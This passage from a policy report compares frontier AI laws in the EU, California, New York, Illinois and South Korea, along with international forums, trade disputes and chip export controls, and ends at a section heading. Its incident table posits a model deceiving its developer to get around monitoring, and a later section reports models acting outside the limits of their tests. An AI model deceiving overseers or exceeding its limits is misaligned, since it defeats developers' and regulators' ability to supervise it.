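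South Korea requires a developer above the threshold to assess and reduce risks and to send the results to the science ministry. If the developer doesn't comply, the ministry must first order a correction, and it can impose a fine only if the developer disobeys that order. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no existing model met all the criteria. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, about 15,000 times the Korean maximum.

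Japan's AI law asks businesses to cooperate with the government, which may investigate problems and give advice. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but no law has followed.

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating it six months later. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal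 proposals as of early December, including a revised bill from Trahan. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

### One model under three laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at a steady rate over 90 days, and plans to release it in California, the EU and South Korea. The training run passes the EU threshold on the third day and the California and South Korean thresholds on the thirtieth. But the company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU threshold. If its managers approve the training plan on 1 April, the notice is due by 15 April, even if training starts in June.

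Before release, the company tests whether the model can help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks. One set of tests can satisfy all three governments, but their reporting requirements differ. California requires a summary of the results on the company's website, the EU requires technical documentation that its AI Office can ask to see, and South Korea requires a submission to the ministry. The EU also requires a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and a representative in Europe. South Korea requires a local representative from foreign companies above a certain size. California does not require a representative, but a separate state law requires developers to publish information about their training data.

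A company can show that it complies with the EU's rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures from 2025. If it uses another method, it must convince the European Commission that the method is adequate.

Once the model is on sale, the laws differ most over which incidents the company has to report. South Korea leaves the company to design its own system for monitoring and responding to incidents, so the clearest differences are between California and the EU. The EU column below uses the amended AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

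| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves use stolen weights to attack a hospital, and a patient dies | Report within 15 days | Report without undue delay |
| Thieves copy the weights but have not used them | No duty to report | Outside the Act's definition, but the Code of Practice asks for a report within five days |
| A criminal uses the model to wreck part of a power grid; the damage is $200 million and nobody is hurt | No duty to report | Report without undue delay |
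| The model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Report within 15 days if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe | Outside the Act's definition |

California's law does not cover the power grid case because it counts property damage only above $1 billion. The EU definition requires actual harm, so it does not cover the case of the deceptive model, which might be the most useful warning of the four.

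The laws also treat unreleased models differently. If the company used its model only for its own research, it would still have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The AI Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission counts internal use as a market release if the company needs the model to provide a service to others.

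None of these duties directly forbids what another requires. The closest they come to conflicting is over secrecy. California allows redactions in published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law. If a Korean official ordered the company to keep a test result confidential, the company would have to justify redacting it on one of the listed grounds.

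Most of the cost therefore comes from duplication. The company could keep separate procedures for each market, or report everything on either list within the shortest deadline. The second choice is simpler, and it would extend each government's rules beyond its borders.

### How EU rules can spread without a treaty

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows a strict rule may want its local competitors to be bound by it too.

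Whether companies apply a European rule worldwide depends on how easily they can separate their European business. Suppose the EU requires a company to test its model, and a separate European model would cost $50 million a year. The company will probably release the tested model worldwide, because it only has to test the weights once and using them outside Europe adds almost no cost. Now suppose the EU bans a feature that earns $200 million a year elsewhere, and switching it off for European users costs $1 million. The company will switch it off in Europe and keep selling it in other markets. The AI Act's ban on software that reads workers' emotions is a rule of this second kind.

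Safety rules for frontier models are therefore good candidates for the de facto effect, at least where they concern the model itself. Rules about who receives a report or what a label looks like are much easier to confine to one region.

### Have companies followed the EU?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code asks developers to adopt a safety framework and evaluate each model against it. The companies that signed sell largely the same models in Europe and America.

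But several of these companies had similar frameworks before the EU required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. According to the Californian law, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks. They can also meet the law's reporting duty through a system card, the document that many of them already published with a new model. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento seem to have copied the companies at least as much as the reverse.

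Changes that companies made after the Code appeared are better evidence of European influence. The Code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and Google added it to its own framework that September. The timing fits the Brussels effect, though Google might have made the change anyway. OpenAI had moved the other way in April 2025, removing persuasion from the main risks in its framework even though drafts of the Code were already public.

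Companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from users based in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, not the AI Act. Still, the episode shows that a developer can sometimes treat Europe as a separate market without training a new model, by refusing to license the existing one there.

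The evidence is clearer within the United States. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks, so a developer can satisfy both with one document. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. A developer might avoid one state, but it probably wouldn't give up customers in all three to escape a reporting duty.

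### Which governments copied which?

New York's law is the best evidence of copying. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. The version passed in June would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

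MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text of New York's bill. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Both states' laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York also copied California's list of AI's possible benefits, including "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

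New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's 15 days. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says Illinois modelled its law on both states, and the Illinois law also has a 72-hour deadline. It also requires annual outside audits from January 2028, a first among the states according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Copying thus lowered New York's fines but then spread its stricter deadline to Illinois. The later part of this sequence resembles the spread of TRIPS-plus clauses, where each agreement became a starting point for the next, although no state threatened another with tariffs.

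The three states also prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses that let a developer meet some state duties by following equivalent or stricter federal rules. In California and New York these clauses cover only incident reports, while in Illinois they also cover frameworks and audits. State officials decide which federal rules qualify. The clauses are a one-way form of mutual recognition, and they don't extend to foreign rules, so an incident report filed with the EU doesn't satisfy California's reporting requirement.

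European influence on American states is harder to find. California and the EU define AI in nearly the same terms, as a machine-based system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". But both definitions closely follow one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development revised in 2023, so the similarity probably comes from that common source rather than from California copying the EU.

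California's computing threshold comes from an October 2023 order by President Biden, which required developers to report on models trained with more than "10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". California's law uses the same phrase. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and South Korea all use the number in their rules. An early rule can thus influence later laws even after it is revoked.

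South Korea's law looks more European in other respects. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, five months after the EU published the AI Act. The Korean law sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loan decisions, much as the EU does for "high-risk" ones. It requires labels on AI-generated content and applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. But it bans no uses of AI, and its fines are far lower than the EU's. Korean legislators had been considering AI bills since 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the EU probably influenced the law's content more than the decision to legislate.

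Other governments adopted the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a bill that did so in December 2024, and Vietnam passed a law with risk levels a year later. Japan also had the EU's example but chose a law without penalties. Its government said it wanted to make the country the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU began to change its own AI law before most of it applied. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the Parliament gave its approval on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final regulation dates from 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main rules on high-risk uses would have applied.

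| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for each country to open a testing programme (a "sandbox") for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
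| Bans on AI for making intimate deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendments also simplified some duties for smaller companies but left the main duties for frontier models in place, so the Commission's power to fine frontier developers took effect on schedule. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a deadline set by the original Act.

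One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Under the AI Act, a company that follows official standards is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A hospital software company would have had to comply in 2026 or 2027 without knowing which tests regulators would accept. Other governments also had less to copy while the standards were missing.

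Observers disagree about how far the EU retreated. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, points out that the amendments reversed nothing already in force and added two bans. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and believes they mainly gave Brussels more time. Both views are compatible with the table, which consists mostly of postponements. But companies that spent money preparing for August 2026, and governments that were thinking of copying the EU's deadlines, have learned that those deadlines can move. The United States was also threatening trade measures over European technology rules during this period, so it is harder to know how much of the retreat came from doubts about the Act itself.

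### A template or a warning?

Supporters of early legislation can point to how similar the newer laws are. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to have a plan for severe risks, protect model weights and report serious incidents. These laws passed within about two years, without a treaty or tariff threats between the governments. Patent law, by contrast, had no international minimum standards for its content for more than a century after the Paris Convention.

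Bills that failed or were narrowed support the opposite case. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill's successor "much narrower" and describes its approach as very light-touch. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. Canada's AI bill, introduced in 2022, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Britain put off its promised law, and Japan declined to set penalties.

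Not all of these cases are evidence that the EU's example deterred governments. Canada's bill died because of a political crisis, and press reports linked the British delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. California's governor objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The AI Act does regulate particular uses, so he was hardly objecting to following the EU.

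Each case is stronger for a different part of the AI Act. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which cover thousands of ordinary companies, including employers and banks. Colorado postponed similar rules, and South Korea attached weak penalties to its own. The AI Act's rules for frontier models apply to a few large developers that already did much of what the law requires. The EU kept these rules on schedule, and three American states passed laws with similar duties. Cost may explain this pattern better than imitation, because a rule is easier to copy when the companies it affects have already paid most of the cost of complying.

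Early legislators have therefore had more influence on the wording of later laws than on other governments' willingness to legislate. New York had already passed its own bill when it adopted California's text, and South Korea had been debating AI laws for years. Countries with early patent laws likewise supplied much of the wording of TRIPS, but India and Brazil signed for reasons other than its wording. There is no comparable evidence that the AI Act or SB 53 persuaded a reluctant government to regulate frontier models.

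## International forums and trade pressure over AI rules, 2023 to 2026

While legislatures wrote their own AI laws, governments met to look for points of agreement. Most of their forums can produce only declarations, studies or discussion. Trade measures have more force, but governments have mostly used them to oppose digital regulation or to control the supply of chips.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Does it bind? |
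|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments the host invites, and leading companies | Joint declarations and company pledges | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Shared test methods and joint test exercises | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Members of the Council, the EU and other states that join | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, on states that ratify it, once it is in force |
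| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Scientific reports and discussion | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any country that accepts China's invitation | Under the 2025 proposal, joint projects and coordination of policy | No binding powers proposed |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Political understandings | No |

### Four summits

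Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to cooperate but set no rules.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further by asking companies for commitments. Sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline. The timing suggests that the pledge had some effect, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the pledge. Some signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

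Later summits drew more governments but paid less attention to catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. The declaration was voluntary, so the United States could endorse it even though the head of its delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

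### The institutes and their joint tests

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Most of the institutes are technical bodies that study and test models. China did not join. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The American and British institutes had dropped the word from their own names earlier that year.

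The network has no power over developers, but its work bears on whether countries could accept one another's tests. In a first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. Suppose one institute gives a model ten attempts at each hacking task and another gives it one. If the model has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 65 percent of the tasks at the first institute and 10 percent at the second. Two governments could write the same limit into law and still disagree about whether a model exceeded it.

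The institutes' work resembles the way patent offices share search results, which governments accepted because each office kept the final decision. The institutes' work has also survived a change of US administration, perhaps for the same reason.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025.

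Signing the convention does not by itself oblige a state to carry it out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

The convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This requirement applies to public authorities' use of AI. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in other ways. Governments may exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

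A state could therefore comply without requiring any tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or any protection for model weights. The parties will meet to review how the convention is working, but they can't authorize trade penalties against a member that breaks it. Like the Paris Convention, it lets each state decide most of the content of its own law.

### The United Nations and China's proposed organization

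In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research for governments but is not allowed to tell them what to do. The General Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part in the dialogues, including the many countries that were not invited to the Bletchley Park summit.

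The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States objected to the UN's role in governing AI, although the panel cannot make rules.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate national policies and help poorer countries obtain AI. The proposal did not include inspections of models or penalties for members. The organization's main attraction for many governments is probably access to technology and training, which China could offer in return for support on rules, though at this stage it was not asking members to adopt any particular safety requirement.

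### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject had become more urgent by September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

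Trump and Xi repeated these positions when they met in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites comments Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made on television on 20 November, after returning from the meeting. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from Bessent. One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

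The difference could matter if a warship's computer detects a missile 20 seconds away and launches an interceptor by itself. A person would have to take part in that decision under the first version, but the second could let the computer act alone if a single interception is not a major action. A navy might also argue that an officer was involved by having switched the system on that morning. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

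The promise extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. A company in either country could release a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen without affecting the military agreement.

Trump opposes global regulation, but his government has a system for reviewing AI models before release, which the German Marshall Fund calls strict, though nominally voluntary. American officials could therefore discuss test methods with China without first creating a domestic programme, if both governments wanted to.

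### Are governments shopping for forums?

Forum shopping is when a government takes a subject to whichever organization is most likely to produce the result it wants. China's behaviour fits this fairly well. It supports the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and has proposed an organization headquartered in China. But it also signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations, so it has not limited itself to forums that favour it.

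European governments have favoured the Council of Europe, where they form the majority, but have also joined the summits and the UN dialogue. Britain started the summits and has helped lead the institutes' network, which suits a country with a large testing institute and no law on frontier models. Many developing countries prefer the UN because it gives them a seat. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart.

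The United States is harder to classify. It chose direct talks with China on military AI and a small group of partners on supply chains, and both choices look like forum shopping. But on safety rules for developers, the Trump administration has been avoiding international commitments rather than looking for a better place to negotiate them. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States took its patent proposals to the GATT because it wanted stronger rules than it could get at WIPO.

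American preferences also changed with the president. Biden's government helped found the institutes' network and signed the Council of Europe convention. It also sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. Membership and voting rules were the same under both presidents, so they can't explain the change. The campaign for TRIPS was steadier, keeping much the same aim under Reagan, Bush and Clinton.

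### The Google fine and the Section 301 threat

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google about €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest online platforms treat competitors and business customers. According to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, the Commission found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store.

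Trump announced the next day that the United States would investigate the EU under Section 301, the procedure it had once used to demand that South Korea and Brazil grant drug patents. He predicted a substantial tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

Three days earlier, American lawmakers had already asked Trump to open a Section 301 case against the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). In June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, had argued for investigating the DMA if talks with the Commission failed. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (ITIF, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April that the two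 sides were discussing the law "really for the first time ever".

After the president announces an investigation, USTR still has to initiate the case and ask the foreign government for consultations, as it did in March when it opened a case on excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and 15 other economies. USTR's published releases as of 19 November 2026 include several new Section 301 cases but none on EU digital rules, so the case Trump announced nearly four months earlier apparently remained only a threat.

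The EU or its members were already involved in other Section 301 cases, which can make reports of "the investigation" confusing.

| Subject | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Excess manufacturing capacity | Opened in March 2026; covers the EU and 15 other economies |
| Goods made with forced labour | Opened in March 2026; duties on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, from 24 July |
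| European digital services taxes | Begun in Trump's first term; accounts differ on whether it is still active |
| Germany's payments for new medicines | Opened in June 2026; hearing announced in September |
| DMA fines on American companies | Announced by Trump on 24 July 2026; no opening among USTR's releases |

TTNews describes the old case on digital taxes as dormant and suggests that Trump could use it to act faster than a new investigation would allow. *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls the case ongoing. The case concerns taxes, not AI safety.

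### Was the AI Act a target?

Neither Trump's announcement nor Greer's complaint singled out the AI Act. Trump attacked the fine on Google and earlier action against Apple and Amazon. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer also objected to two other DMA decisions, on Android and Google Search, and to a state-backed loan to Airbus.

The two other decisions do involve AI, but they concern competition. The Commission had opened proceedings in January 2026 to settle how much access Google must give its competitors, including companies that make AI assistants. The maker of a rival assistant might, for example, want it to use the same functions on an Android phone that Google's Gemini uses. The decisions do not determine whether anyone has to test Gemini for dangerous abilities.

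*USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that people in Washington often discuss the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and national digital taxes together. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French AI developer Mistral among the companies USTR named. If USTR had acted on the threat, Mistral would have suffered for European rules that mostly affected its American competitors, much as Brazilian paper makers suffered for Brazil's policy on medicines.

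The AI Act could still become a target. The Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers on 2 August, nine days after Trump's announcement. If it fines an American company for failing to assess a model's risks, Trump could make the same complaint he made about Google. European officials may hesitate to impose such a fine, even though the United States has not specifically threatened this part of the law. This is an inference from their incentives, and no fine under these rules has yet tested it.

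The dispute is partly about what counts as discrimination. By 2025 the Commission had applied the DMA's main duties to seven companies, and ByteDance was the only one without an American parent. Critics see this as evidence that the law singles out American firms. The EU answers that the law selects companies by size and reach, and that many of the largest platforms happen to be American. The EU's rules for frontier models are easier to defend against this charge, because their computing threshold would apply equally to the French company Mistral.

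### Europe's answer

The Commission defended the fine as good for consumers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). TTNews quotes Ireland's ambassador to Washington as telling an interviewer, "We do not discriminate." She hoped for a dialogue about what Trump meant.

The EU also chose not to retaliate against the new forced-labour duties. Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026) reports that the EU explained this choice by saying the duties stayed within the 15 percent limit in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States. A new tariff over the DMA might have broken that limit. Steptoe describes a condition that gave the EU some protection, which would suspend the agreement if the United States did not carry out its promises by the end of 2026.

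American officials continued to make other demands. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that in August they complained about laws requiring companies to check their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. The EU had already narrowed these laws under pressure from businesses, but the Americans said it had not gone far enough. The EU has less reason to make concessions if each one leads to another demand.

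The July threat can't have caused the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI, because the amending regulation was already final on 8 July. Earlier threats might have contributed. In August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the changes, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. But European companies were also asking for a delay, and the technical standards were late, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered. The pressure on EU digital rules is towards weaker regulation, but there is no clear evidence that it weakened the duties on frontier models.

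The United States has made similar demands elsewhere. In April 2026 Greer told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). His office was conducting other Section 301 investigations of them at the time. Even if those investigations concern factories or forced labour, they could help American negotiators obtain digital concessions.

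### AI in trade agreements

Trade agreements affect AI mainly through clauses on digital trade. One of the most important protects source code, the instructions that programmers write. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators can still demand the code when they need it for a specific investigation, inspection or examination.

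If Canada wanted to check a frontier model from California, it could require the company to let Canadian testers use the model before release, since they could test it without seeing the code. It could probably demand the training code after a serious incident. But a law requiring every developer to hand over its code before release might break the agreement, because that would be a general condition of sale rather than part of a specific investigation. It is uncertain whether the clause covers model weights, since they are produced by training and not written as source code.

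Clauses like this one weaken one form of oversight without preventing most testing. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for a similar rule in WTO talks, partly to leave Congress free to regulate technology companies.

The United States' agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from imposing digital taxes that discriminate against American companies and from making them transfer source code as a condition of doing business. Malaysia must also consult the United States before signing some digital agreements with other countries. These terms protect American companies from foreign demands but do not require either country to adopt AI safety rules. The agreement's status was uncertain in 2026.

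In the August 2025 joint statement on their trade agreement, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not agree on which rules counted as such barriers. That promise could be used against safety rules. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones to keep technology from reaching countries of concern.

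A few agreements encourage safer AI. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promised to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI. South Korea joined later. The promise puts mild pressure on governments to raise their standards, but they could probably meet it by publishing a short set of voluntary principles. The agreement contains nothing as definite as TRIPS's minimum patent term of 20 years.

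### WTO rules on technical barriers

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already covers safety and other technical requirements for products. It allows governments to protect health, safety and national security, but their rules must not restrict trade more than necessary. Governments should base these rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and must notify other members of certain new rules before adopting them. The EU notified other members of its draft AI Act in 2021.

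Under TRIPS, a government can complain that another country's patent protection is too weak, while the usual complaint under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is that a foreign requirement is unnecessarily strict.

Suppose the EU requires a surgical robot that uses AI to pass 500 hours of tests, and a Korean manufacturer thinks 100 hours would ensure the same safety. South Korea could ask the EU to justify the extra 400 hours. If the EU's test followed an international standard, WTO judges would presume that it did not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If South Korea required no tests, the EU could not use the WTO agreement to challenge that, even if the robots were dangerous.

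International standards could therefore make national tests more alike, and a government that adopted a strict international standard would be safer from legal challenge. The agreement prevents some unnecessary requirements, but it sets no minimum, so governments remain free to require nothing.

It also applies only to goods. A hospital that buys the robot imports a good, but if its staff use an American model over the internet, they are buying a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement with looser rules on technical requirements. Most companies use frontier models this way. A government that lost a case could also block the ruling by appealing to the inactive Appellate Body.

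### Advanced chips

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in order to slow its military and AI development. The rules include no offer of chips in return for China testing its models or protecting their weights.

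In January 2025 the Biden administration came closer to using chips to raise standards abroad. It proposed a rule that would have placed limits on chip exports to more than 100 countries outside a group of close allies. Data centre companies in those countries could have obtained more chips by meeting American requirements for physical and computer security. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

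Under the rule, a company in such a country that wanted chips for a large data centre could have qualified for a bigger allowance by guarding the building, checking its staff and protecting its network against intruders. These measures would have made it harder to steal any model weights stored there. This was issue linkage, with access to chips tied to one AI safety requirement, but the rule did not require the company to test models for dangerous abilities.

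The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries on the lower tier. It has since attached security conditions to individual deals. In November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can help protect model weights, but their main purpose is to keep computing power away from China.

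The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the American government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. On 16 November 2026, days before the Shenzhen understanding became public, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips again. The News International reports that the new measures also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies can use computing power.

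Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. That keeps a trade dispute from ending the understanding, but it also means that neither government was using chips to obtain safety commitments. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chip controls may reduce the number of powerful models that China can train. They may also make Chinese officials suspect that American safety proposals are another attempt to hold China back, and they give Chinese companies more reason to develop chips that the United States can't withhold.

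### Pax Silica

The United States also launched the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement with partner countries on the supply of AI technology, in December 2025. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

The Pax Silica declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Its signatories want to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off, and to keep sensitive technology from countries they distrust. For example, if a Japanese chip factory bought a purified mineral only from China, the partners might help pay for a second refinery in Australia so that a Chinese export ban would not halt production.

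This kind of cooperation concerns supply and security. It might improve protection for data centres, but the declaration has no legal force and sets no duties to test models or report incidents. Its signatories produce much of the memory, materials and machinery that advanced chips require, but they have not made access to any of it conditional on how safely a country's developers behave.

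## What the patent record predicts for AI safety rules

In the 1980s the United States used access to its market to change other countries' patent laws. In 2026 American companies designed most of the chips that other countries needed for advanced AI, but the American government asked for few safety commitments in return. The table compares five conditions that helped produce TRIPS with the corresponding conditions for AI safety rules. The importance of each condition is inferred from one successful case.

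| Condition | Patents, 1986 to 1994 | AI safety, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful state wants the rule | Yes, the United States under three presidents | No committed sponsor, though the United States and China are talking |
| An industry gains from it | Yes, makers of drugs, software and branded goods | Partly, and perhaps not for long |
| There is something to offer in exchange | Yes, farm goods, textiles and relief from threats | Yes, chips and tariff cuts, but governments rarely tie them to safety |
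| A forum can impose sanctions | Only once the WTO replaced the GATT | No |
| Other countries can see breaches | Yes for laws and products, less so for weak enforcement | Yes for laws, mostly no for what developers do |

### Sponsors and industries

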